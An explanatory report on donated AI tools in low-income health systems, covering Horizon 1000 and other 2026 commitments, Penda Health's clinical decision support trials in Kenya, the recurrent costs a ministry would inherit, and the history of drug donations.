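# Donated AI in low-income health systems and its long-term costs

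## What is a donated AI deployment, and who pays for it now?

A donated AI deployment is an AI tool used in routine medical care for which someone other than the health system pays all or most of the cost. The tool might check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, answer nurses' questions about treatment guidelines, or turn conversations with patients into clinical notes. The donor might be an AI company, a charitable foundation or a foreign government. Most donations run for a fixed number of years. At the handover, the donor stops paying, and the health ministry or clinic must pay for the tool, replace it or give it up. Few AI tools in poorer countries have reached that point, so the best evidence about handovers comes from older donations, such as medicines, hospital equipment and vaccines.

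Horizon 1000 is a prominent current example. In January 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the Gates Foundation, a large private funder of global health, committed $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the gift as "funding, technology, and technical support". The tools should help nurses find their way through long clinical guidelines and take over some of their paperwork.

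Rwanda will start by testing the technology in a little over 50 clinics, the Associated Press reported in *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026), and the joint funding covers two years. Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow, according to Cullinan's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026). In *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (allAfrica, July 2026), the Kigali newspaper The New Times still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan.

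Fifty million dollars across 1,000 clinics is at most $50,000 per clinic, and less if some of it pays for central costs. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor *Expanding access to health care through AI*, the launch post by the foundation's chair (Gates, 2026), breaks the sum down into cash, access to the model and staff time, or names who will pay after 2028. Cullinan reported that Gates told an audience in Davos that people in Africa should have an AI health adviser "without having to pay anything for it", which leaves open what governments would pay.

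### The case for giving

The case for donating AI starts from a shortage of health workers. Gates puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortfall at nearly six million, and cites a World Health Organization estimate that low-quality care contributes to six to eight million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people against a recommended four, and Gates wrote that closing that gap would take 180 years at the current pace. That figure is hard to reconcile with Cullinan's report from Davos the same week that Rwanda had set out two years earlier to quadruple its health workforce in four years and had almost done so. The shortage is real either way, but how long it lasts affects how long anyone will need the tool, and therefore the eventual cost.

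Gates also told a meeting in Rwanda in July that if AI takes its normal course, it will go to the rich countries, because they have the data centres and the customers with money (speech in allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). Waiting for the price to fall harms sick people.

Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, told the Davos audience about mobile clinics that screen Sudanese refugees in Chad for tuberculosis. The camps have no radiologists, so without software nobody would read the X-rays. Anyone who objects to donated tools because of their long-term cost has to account for places like this.

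### What the donor actually hands over

The form of a donation matters as much as its size, because it determines how the recipient can use the donation and what stops when the donor leaves.

Cash is the most flexible form of donation because the recipient can spend it with any supplier, or on training, within the donor's terms. One example is the Gates Foundation's pledge of up to $7.5 million over three years to the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which is meant to help AI projects in the country grow.

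Usage credits are a prepaid allowance for calling a company's AI model or renting its computers, and the holder can spend them only with that company. In November 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, committed $100 million in cloud and AI credits to health projects, with Kenyan providers among the participants, according to Whitehead (2026) in *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects*. The programme runs for five years, according to Njaaga in *Sh13bn initiative targets global healthcare gaps through AI*. The face value of credits is a poor measure of generosity because the company sets the price of what they buy. A dollar of credits may cost the company much less than a dollar, and may be worth less than a dollar to a ministry that would rather spend the money on nurses.

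A software licence is permission to use a program, often for a set term. Donors have bought many licences for programmes that screen for tuberculosis with computer-aided detection, software that scores a chest X-ray for signs of the disease. Computer-aided detection is among the few AI tools whose subsidies have begun to run out. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026), a charity that negotiates prices for health products, reported in July that many of the licences are expiring and that domestic budgets cannot cover the renewal prices.

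Devices and the infrastructure they need are also donated, often by a different donor. In Rwanda, the Global Fund has paid for electrical power in health facilities and for disease surveillance databases. A clinic may therefore run one donor's AI assistant on power paid for by another, and the two subsidies may end in different years.

A donated deployment also includes the time of engineers. They connect the model to patient records, write the standing instructions that guide its answers, and test each change. This work can greatly improve a tool. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar whose model at first avoided answering about a third of questions by telling the user to see a doctor. Rewriting the instructions cut that to roughly 3%. A ministry that takes over the software also needs people who can do this work.

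### Three ways to supply a model, and three bills

In the most common arrangement, the company keeps the model in a data centre, and the clinic's computer sends it questions and receives answers over the internet. The assistant that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built on an OpenAI model works like this. The clinic gets the strongest models available without needing powerful hardware. But somebody pays for every question, so the bill grows as staff use the tool more, and the company decides when to change the price or retire the version that the clinic tested. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) lists cost, privacy, regulatory compliance and reproducibility as difficulties with company-hosted models.

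A donated deployment also needs a working connection. Most clinical AI needs one constantly, according to *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on an offline diagnostic assistant, and coverage across sub-Saharan Africa is uneven. Rwanda has done better than most countries. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said in Davos that internet access now reaches around 97% of the population. Yet only 36% of the country's 1,300 health posts, the small rural outposts of primary care, have internet access, and 54% have a working computer, according to health ministry figures cited by the Global Fund. These figures measure different things, and possibly different years. A village can have a signal while its health post has no internet subscription or computer.

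A second way is to put the model on a device in the clinic. Ren's assistant runs entirely on an ordinary Android phone or tablet. It searches 87 guideline documents stored on the device, passes the three most relevant passages to a small language model, and shows an answer with citations in tens of seconds, or longer on cheaper hardware. After set-up it works offline, questions about patients stay on the device, and nobody pays per question.

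The drawback is lower quality. Ren's model has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, because little more will fit. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians, a 30-billion-parameter model on a server scored roughly five times higher. Ren compared two small models and chose the less helpful one because the other made dangerous errors. The system is still a prototype. A planned field test fell through, so all the evidence comes from benchmarks, and another AI model did most of the marking.

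Software that runs locally still has ongoing costs. In January 2022 the Stop TB Partnership, which supplies tuberculosis programmes through its Global Drug Facility, published a price list for CAD4TB, one of the X-ray readers. A perpetual licence cost $12,750, the box that runs it offline $2,750, and installation and training $1,150, with one year of support included. Each further year of support cost $5,100, or 40% of the licence price, though a three-year extension reduced that to $3,825 a year. For a busy programme, this could still be far cheaper than paying for each image. The Stop TB Partnership had earlier estimated that the saving could be up to $13,400 a year.

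Finally, the recipient can run the model on its own servers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the full set of parameters that training produced, and anyone with suitable machines can download and use them. A ministry could host such a model in the capital and let its clinics call it. It would owe no fee per question, and no company could withdraw or alter the model. It would owe for the servers, the electricity and the engineers, and this is where many health systems are weakest. (The categories overlap somewhat, since Ren's phone assistant also uses published weights.)

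Owning a copy of a model also lets the owner test it again. Ren needed a second, larger model to grade his system's answers, and chose an open one partly because he could run it on his own machine and repeat the scoring for free. The closed models he considered charge for every call, and an outsider cannot reproduce their results. A ministry that wants to recheck a donated tool every year would face the same choice between open and closed models.

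### The money in 2026

Horizon 1000 is much smaller than the commitments that followed it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million over four years. The foundation contributes grants, programme design and expertise, and Anthropic contributes Claude credits and technical staff time, Quartz reported. In September the Gates Foundation announced its own larger plan to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026).

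| Commitment | Sum and period | Form | Part for health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1000 (OpenAI and Gates Foundation) | $50 million; 1,000 clinics by 2028 | Funding, technology, technical support | All |
| Anthropic and Gates Foundation | $200 million over four years | Grants, Claude credits, technical support | The largest part; no figure given |
| Gates Foundation AI plan | At least $1 billion over two years | Funding for partner organisations | About 40% |
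| AWS health initiative | $100 million over five years | Cloud and AI credits | All |
| Global Fund tuberculosis screening | $170 million over the four years to January 2026 | Investment in AI-based screening | All |

Only some of the health money will reach a clinic. The health part of the Anthropic partnership includes screening candidate vaccines and drugs for polio, HPV and pre-eclampsia, and improving forecasts of malaria and tuberculosis. The health share of the Gates plan, 40% or about $400 million, also covers drug and vaccine discovery, along with decision support for frontline workers. Another 40% goes to education, some of it in American classrooms, 10% to agriculture, and 10% to groundwork such as datasets in neglected languages. The rows cannot safely be added up because the foundation's announcement does not make clear whether the $1 billion includes its share of the two partnerships.

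The Gates Foundation is a funder in three of the five rows, so a change of mind by its board could affect many clinics at once.

### Less aid to fall back on

These gifts arrive while ordinary aid is shrinking fast. Official development assistance, the grants and cheap loans that governments give to poorer countries, fell by 23.1% in 2025, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles the statistics. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall. The OECD expects a further drop of 5.8% in 2026. Horizon 1000 came roughly a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the main American aid agency, as Adegoke (2026) noted in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*. Some of the remaining American aid now goes through contracts with American technology firms, including the drone-delivery company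 Zipline.

Direct aid from these donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3% to $29.2 billion, which implies a loss of about $10 billion in one year. The health share of the Gates plan is about $200 million a year for the whole world. The comparison is rough, since aid also pays for food, schools and roads, but the Gates money clearly does not replace the lost aid. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, expects the $1 billion to grow, but told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for what governments have cut.

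Cuts in donor funding make a free tool more attractive to a health ministry, because there are fewer other offers, but they also leave the ministry less able to take over the cost later. The tuberculosis licences already show this difficulty, which the Clinton Health Access Initiative blames on the funding cuts as well as the expiry dates. In response, it has negotiated a yearly fee of $2,500 to $2,850 per X-ray unit, down from the $7,000 to $12,000 that programmes had paid.

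### Which countries are poor enough to count

That lower fee is open to public and non-profit buyers in all 138 countries that the World Bank classes as low-, lower-middle- or upper-middle-income, according to the European AIDS Treatment Group's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026). The range is enormous. The World Bank sorts countries by national income per person and redraws the groups every July. In its July 2025 list a low-income country had $1,135 a year or less, and the group included Rwanda, Uganda, Malawi, Mozambique, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Lower-middle-income countries, with up to $4,495, included Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, Tanzania and India. South Africa was upper-middle-income. (The "least developed countries" of aid statistics are a separate United Nations list, which overlaps with the low-income group.)

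Of the four countries Gates named for Horizon 1000, only Rwanda was in the low-income group. Much of the research on AI in clinics also comes from lower-middle-income countries, especially Kenya. A result from a private clinic in Nairobi with computers, reliable internet and paying patients may not carry over to a health post in Malawi. The income gap probably matters even more for cost than for accuracy, because a fee Kenya could afford might be too high for Chad.

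### What could go wrong

The first worry is dependence. Here, a health system depends on a tool if losing it would leave patients worse off than if they had never had it, or if leaving is so costly that the supplier can raise the price. This can happen when staff stop practising a skill or a ministry lets its old paper system lapse. Losing a useful tool does not by itself count as dependence, since the years of use were still a gain.

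Donated tools may also pull a health system towards what donors have to offer. Sands, whose own fund has spent heavily on AI, warned in Davos against "running around with a whole lot of hammers looking for nails", and pointed out that many African clinics lack internet access and some lack power. Rwanda has its own priorities, and donations can be checked against them. Ingabire wants help for more than 60,000 community health workers, who see malaria in about 70% of their cases, and better forecasts of medicine shortages.

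The last worry is that nobody will be responsible when a tool fails. Language is a likely cause of failure. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that tools that do not work in Kinyarwanda would be "a serious barrier to effective care". Ren withdrew a version in English and Swahili, reasoning that instructions on which patients' safety depends should not go out in a language in which nobody has evaluated them. When a tool is donated, the person able to make that decision may work for the donor and may leave when the funding ends.

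## What would a government pay for when the free period ends?

A health ministry that takes over a donated AI tool also takes on several annual costs. The fee for the AI model is the easiest to look up but probably one of the smaller ones.

| Recurrent cost | What it pays for | Who tends to pay during the free period |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | Each call to the company's model | Donor, often in usage credits |
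| Hosting | Servers for the software around the model | Donor |
| Connectivity | An internet subscription for each clinic | Clinic, ministry or a different donor |
| Devices | Replacement computers, tablets and phones | Donor for the first set |
| Electronic record | Upkeep of the patient record that the tool reads | Health system or an earlier donor |
| Training | Teaching new staff as others leave | Donor at launch, then the health system |
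| Support | Engineers and a help desk | Donor |
| Monitoring | Checking the tool's advice | Donor, often through a research grant |

The last column generalises from a few cases, and the split varies between projects. Donors seem more willing to pay for what is specific to their tool than for things the clinic needed anyway, such as an internet subscription. Health workers' time rarely appears in the accounts because the ministry already pays their salaries, but training still takes them away from patients.

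Older digital health projects show how large the yearly bill can be. *Developing a point-of-care electronic medical record system for TB/HIV co-infected patients* describes a clinic in Lilongwe, Malawi, that spent about $103,000 to build and install its record system. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid for upkeep, which came to about $3,000 a quarter. The clinic could only hope that the health ministry would later take on some of the upkeep costs.

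Free software does not eliminate costs either. Kenya's national cancer registry runs on open-source software, so hospitals pay no licence fee for it. *Determining the total cost of ownership and end user perception* reports that they still had to pay for equipment, operating systems and security software. The average total ranged from 0.6 million shillings (roughly $4,600) for the cheapest group of hospitals and clinics to 2.8 million (roughly $21,500) for the most expensive. The national body that runs the registry paid for most of the development and training.

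A programme that gave phones and an app to community health workers in Uttar Pradesh, India, cost $17,526 to start and $174,368 a year to run, about ten times as much. *Cost analysis of implementing mHealth intervention for maternal, newborn & child health* attributes 62.5% of the running cost to staff, 15.4% to travel and only 3.6% to internet use. *Costing electronic private sector malaria surveillance in the Greater Mekong Subregion* found that recurrent costs made up 47% to 88% of the total in three Southeast Asian countries that set up electronic malaria reporting. The total cost was still affordable, at 0.5% to 1.5% of the national malaria budgets.

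Recurrent costs can also be a small share of the total. They were low relative to other costs for electronic vaccination registries in Tanzania and Zambia, but *The costs of developing, deploying and maintaining electronic immunisation registries* counted the cost of writing the software, including systems that the two countries later shelved. A government that inherits a finished tool does not pay for that again. Its yearly cost depends on how it hosts the data, who maintains the system and how much training it continues.

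### What Penda Health's first study found

The best-documented AI tool of this kind is AI Consult, which Penda Health runs inside the electronic patient record at its Kenyan clinics. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without details that identify the patient. The reply appears as a traffic light. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can leave unopened. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician still makes every decision.

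In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

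These figures imply that, by the panel's standards, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. An error could be as minor as failing to give the patient advice. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

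The tool did little at first. Penda tracked how often visits ended with a red warning unresolved, and ran the tool silently for a comparison group of clinicians who could not see its advice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups in the first month, so clinicians were often ignoring good warnings. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest. Korom and colleagues concluded that the results depended on this work as well as on a capable model and a good fit with the clinic's routine.

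The government would therefore also have to pay for coaching, which must continue as staff leave and new ones arrive. A much simpler technology in Rwanda also needed support. The country's national system of text-message reporting by community health workers increased the use of maternal and child health services only where the health system provided extra support, according to the review by Abdi, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*.

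Penda was also unusually well prepared. It had used electronic records since 2017, and by 2020 it had added automatic reminders based on fixed rules for common conditions. Within a year, alongside other quality work, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to more than 90%. The rules covered only some conditions, so Penda moved on to a language model. But a ministry that has neither reminders nor a language model might get much of the benefit by starting with reminders, which carry no model fees.

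OpenAI paid for the 2025 study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who did the rating. The blinding gives some protection against bias, but a separate trial with patients' health as its main outcome was needed.

### The 2026 trial

Penda's next study was that trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda cloud credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

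The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

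Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

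Physicians reviewing a sample of 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis as appropriate (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan as appropriate (1.71) and the notes as complete (1.68) when the clinician had the AI tool. The model fee averaged $0.04 per patient.

The main disagreement about this evidence is whether better notes mean better care. Clinicians can copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a physician who reads only the record may partly be grading the AI's writing. When Agweyu and colleagues looked at specific decisions, they found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescribing, or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Some of those comparisons involved very few patients, so a modest gain could easily have gone undetected.

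In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly by putting physicians on site at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Reviewers preferred the treatment plans that health workers wrote with AI help, but the on-site physicians saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The AI advice led to fewer negative malaria tests and more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, but the extra tests did not find significantly more of those conditions. An AI tool can therefore also raise or lower a ministry's laboratory bill.

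### How the failure rate can be higher and the odds ratio below 1

In the Kenyan trial, the tool looks slightly worse in the raw percentages, with an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08, but better after adjustment. Both calculations are correct, and the difference probably comes from how patients were spread across clinics.

Clinicians were randomly assigned to have the tool or not, but the two groups did not see equal numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If clinics like Zimmerman have more failures for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, they will raise the failure rate more in the group with the tool than in the group without it.

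| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

In this example the tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, yet its overall failure rate is higher because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted analysis avoids this problem by giving each clinic and clinician a separate baseline rate and estimating how much the tool changes it. In the real trial the estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's result was very uncertain. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is still too imprecise to establish a benefit.

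The trial was too small to settle the matter because treatment failure was so rare. The researchers had planned for a large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, and calculated that they needed 9,000 patients. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients. Under the trial's planning assumptions, confirming a 23% reduction in treatment failure would take between 40,000 and 50,000 patients.

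Bilal Mateen, a co-author and chief AI officer at PATH, the health charity that sponsored the trial, gave a much higher figure in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, saying a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Agweyu and colleagues give a similar figure, more than 100,000, for outcomes such as hospital admission and death, which happened to only 31 patients in the trial. A standard calculation for a 23% reduction in events that rare gives about 140,000 patients, so Mateen's figure probably refers to those outcomes.

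There may also be little for the tool to improve. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, pointed out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Penda's care was also good to begin with. The tool could plausibly do more in a weaker clinic, but that clinic would find it harder to supply the computers and coaching.

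### A worked budget

Suppose a ministry takes over a tool like AI Consult in 1,000 clinics, the number that Horizon 1000 aims to reach, and those clinics handle 10 million consultations a year. At $0.04 per consultation, the model fees would be $400,000 a year.

The other items rest on assumptions. Penda and its software supplier offer outsiders a demonstration copy of the system for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month in hosting. The budget assumes that each of 50 districts runs one copy at the top price. It also assumes 50 trainers at $15,000 a year each, including travel, and 15 engineers and help-desk staff at $30,000 each. Monitoring covers 10,000 visits a year at $10 each, with physicians judging samples of the tool's advice much as the trial's panel did. Salaries vary widely between countries, so a ministry should replace these figures with its own.

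Some clinics already have computers, a connection and a working electronic record. For the others, the budget adds three computers per clinic at the Malawian price of $1,400. It spreads that price over five years, the working life that *Cost-consequence analysis of a digital health-enabled non-communicable disease management intervention in Ghana* assumes for computers. It allows $50 a month per clinic for an internet subscription. It bases the cost of maintaining the record on the Malawian clinic's $12,000 a year for 11 workstations, or about $1,090 each.

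| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 10 million consultations at $0.04 | $400,000 |
| Hosting | 50 copies at $500 a month | $300,000 |
| Training and coaching | 50 people at $15,000 | $750,000 |
| Support | 15 people at $30,000 | $450,000 |
| Monitoring | 10,000 visits at $10 | $100,000 |
| Cost where clinics are already equipped | | $2,000,000 |
| Connectivity | 1,000 clinics at $50 a month | $600,000 |
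| Computers | 3,000 at $1,400, over five years | $840,000 |
| Upkeep of the record | 3,000 computers at $1,090 | $3,270,000 |
| Cost where clinics start with nothing | | $6,710,000 |

Model fees make up 20% of the smaller bill and 6% of the larger one, so even if the AI company supplied its model free forever, an equipped health system would still have to pay about $1.6 million a year. Halving the cost of trainers would raise the 20% share to about 25%, and doubling it would lower the share to about 15%.

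Two of the estimates are especially weak. The Malawian upkeep figure is probably too high, because a national record would share its engineers across many clinics. The hosting price, however, is for a demonstration copy. Penda and its supplier would negotiate a separate price for a full commercial licence, which could be expensive and is missing from both totals.

A newer model or a different number of calls could also raise or lower the model fee. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because a slow answer arrives after the clinician has told the patient what to do. The tool made more than 8,000 calls a day during the 2025 study, while Penda recorded about 1,100 visits a day, so a visit can easily involve seven calls. At $0.16 per consultation, model fees would be half of the smaller bill. Penda built the tool so that it can swap models, which should help keep the price down.

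Model fees rise with the number of patients, while most other costs rise with the number of clinics. A rural health post with 2,000 consultations a year would owe $80 in model fees and $600 for its internet connection. The cost per patient is therefore likely to be highest in the remote places donors most want to reach.

### Would the savings cover it?

The strongest financial argument for the tool is lower spending on antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that this spending was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (range $0.04 to $0.25), a saving larger than the model fee. Prescribing rates for patients with fever did not change, so clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs. The researchers made this comparison, along with others for several drug categories, after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result.

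If the saving held across 10 million consultations, it would come to $1.5 million, nearly four times the model fees but less than the $2 million total for equipped clinics. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this result may change once the full cost of ownership is counted. The ministry may not receive the saving either. Penda's patients pay in cash or through insurance, so the saving went largely to them and their insurers. A public system that buys cheap generic antibiotics in bulk probably has less to save.

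The health benefit is harder to price. If the best estimate from the trial is right, the tool would prevent 50,000 treatment failures a year across 10 million consultations. That works out to about $40 per failure prevented in equipped clinics and $134 in clinics that start with no equipment. Many of those failures would be return visits for a lingering illness, but some would be far more serious. At the pessimistic end of the trial's range, the tool would lead to 10,000 extra failures a year, and the ministry would pay the same amount for it.

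These sums are small beside a national health budget, and a ministry might reasonably pay them for better diagnoses even without proof that patients recover faster. But the same money could buy text-message appointment reminders, which have firmer evidence behind them. Abdi and colleagues pooled 12 African trials with 6,448 participants and found that reminders roughly doubled the odds that patients attended appointments. Most of those trials also had weaknesses, but they measured whether patients turned up.

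### Who pays for AI tools now

For many tools already in use, nobody has agreed to pay once the free period ends. Salient Advisory, an American consultancy, studied AI tools that help health supply chains forecast demand for medicines, plan purchases and process invoices. Its 2026 report identified at least 20 such tools in Africa and examined five in depth. Only one of the five, Distripha, earns money directly from its users, according to Launch Base Africa's *Donor-Backed AI Health Tools Proliferate Across Africa, but Sustainability Remains Elusive*. It sells subscriptions to private pharmacies in Morocco and Spain. Grants support the other four.

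The largest of the grant-funded tools is ForLab Plus, which more than 5,700 public health facilities in Ethiopia use to forecast their needs. It spread nationally because the government required facilities to submit their forecasts through it. The Gates Foundation funded its development and rollout, with the long-term aim that the government would take over the payments, but Ethiopia has not yet decided whether to budget for it. The supplier credits the platform with saving $38 million in planned purchases, which would give the government a good reason to pay even if the claim is only partly right.

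In Kenya, a planning tool called SMArT serves around 1,000 facilities in five counties. The national government has endorsed it, but the Gates Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation fund it. A Ghanaian project to combine scattered data on HIV supplies has been on hold since 2024 because its funding ran out.

The Gates Foundation paid for Salient's report and for several of the tools in it. The foundation and the Global Fund also gave input to the report, according to Mining Weekly's *AI Is Strengthening African Health Supply Chains* (2026). A funder has little reason to exaggerate how much its own projects depend on it, so the finding on donor reliance is believable. The savings figures are less trustworthy because suppliers reported them, and the report describes the evidence on cost savings as thin. Salient also recommends that governments measure their supply chain costs before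 they buy an AI tool, because without a baseline nobody can check a claimed saving.

The five cases may not represent all 20. IT-Online noted that Salient chose to profile tools whose suppliers reported early impact, so these may be closer to covering their costs than the rest. Supply-chain software is also easier to hand over to a ministry than a clinical assistant, because it can save money on drugs that the ministry itself buys.

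### How thin the evidence is

Governments have little research to help them decide whether a tool is worth its yearly cost. Only four of the 86 randomised trials of AI health tools run worldwide between 2018 and 2023 were in low- or middle-income countries, according to a Lancet study cited in the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). At least one more, the Penda trial, has been run since, but it covered one private network in and around Nairobi.

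Most African research on AI in health tests accuracy, but an accurate tool does not necessarily help patients. Abdi and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of five studies of computer-aided detection for tuberculosis. The software flagged 87% of people who had the disease and cleared 74% of those who did not. All five studies were at high risk of bias, and none measured whether patients did better. A tuberculosis programme that must now renew its licences therefore knows roughly how well the software reads X-rays but much less about how many lives it saves.

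In February 2026 the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome, a health research charity, launched Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), a $60 million fund. It pays for tests of decision support tools that frontline health workers use in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The fund will run for three years, according to Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa*. Two research organisations, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab and the African Population and Health Research Center, arranged independent reviews of the proposals, and the foundations made the final choice.

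EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers up to $1 million for three- to twelve-month studies of how a tool fits into daily work, and up to $3 million for one- to two-year studies of its effects. It asks for evidence on health outcomes, consultation time, referrals, and extra costs or savings for patients and health systems. The lead organisation must be based in one of the three regions, and at least 80% of the money must go to organisations there.

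The chosen projects cover more kinds of settings than Penda's clinics. A randomised trial in Malawi compares a digital system for diagnosing pneumonia in children with and without AI support. Another project will test language-model advice in pharmacies, where many people go instead of a clinic, in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Nigeria. An Ethiopian study will add AI support to an existing electronic record in a range of primary care facilities, and an Indian trial covers health workers in Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh. EVAH's *Research Projects* lists no plans for a further call for proposals.

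These studies should give ministries much better figures for staff time, connectivity and support outside a well-run private chain. They may still be too small to show that patients recover more often. The Penda trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks at 16 clinics. At that pace, enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years, so a trial that size would need about twice as many clinics to fit EVAH's two-year limit.

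EVAH will pay only for the deployment that an evaluation requires, not for a tool's wider rollout, so the clinics in its studies may face their own handover when the research ends. Results from the two-year studies are also unlikely before 2028, Horizon 1000's target year, so some governments may have to decide whether to take on the yearly bill without them.

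## What did donated medicines and equipment cost the countries that took them?

Health systems in poor countries have accepted free medicines and equipment for decades, so the record of what those gifts cost is much longer than the record for AI. The results have ranged from a donated drug that helped four countries eliminate river blindness to medicines that the recipient had to pay to destroy.

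### Who pays to deliver a free drug

In a planned drug donation, a company makes extra supplies of one medicine, usually for one disease, and ships them to countries that have agreed to take them. The health ministry and its partners clear the shipment through customs, store it, move it to the districts, train the people who will hand it out, and watch for side effects.

World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines ask the donor to pay for transport, storage, customs clearance and disposal unless the recipient agrees otherwise, according to Permaul Flores, Kohler and colleagues (2023) in *Medicine donations*. The list leaves out the time health workers spend giving the medicine to patients.

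Delivering a donated drug can cost about three-quarters as much as the drug is worth. The global programme against lymphatic filariasis, a worm infection that can cause severe swelling of the limbs, treats whole communities with donated tablets. *Economic evaluations of lymphatic filariasis interventions* puts the average cost of a treatment between 2000 and 2014 at $1.32 including the value of the drugs, and $0.56 without it. On average, then, it cost 56 cents to deliver 76 cents' worth of free tablets.

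Governments paid much of the cash cost of distributing donated drugs. *National Mass Drug Administration Costs for Lymphatic Filariasis Elimination* covers five countries, including Burkina Faso, Egypt and the Philippines, where national governments paid 56% of the cash cost on average, with a range from 9% to 99%. When the value of the donated drugs was included, they could make up more than 90% of the total, so the same campaign can look largely foreign-funded or largely domestic depending on whether the drugs are counted. The donor also has some choice over that value. In 2009 GlaxoSmithKline, which donates one of the drugs, cut its valuation from 19 cents a tablet to 4.5 cents.

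A donated drug can be a small part of a campaign's cost. In a scabies campaign in Fiji, donated ivermectin accounted for 18.3% of the total, and the other costs came to $3.98 per person, according to *Costs of mass drug administration for scabies in Fiji*.

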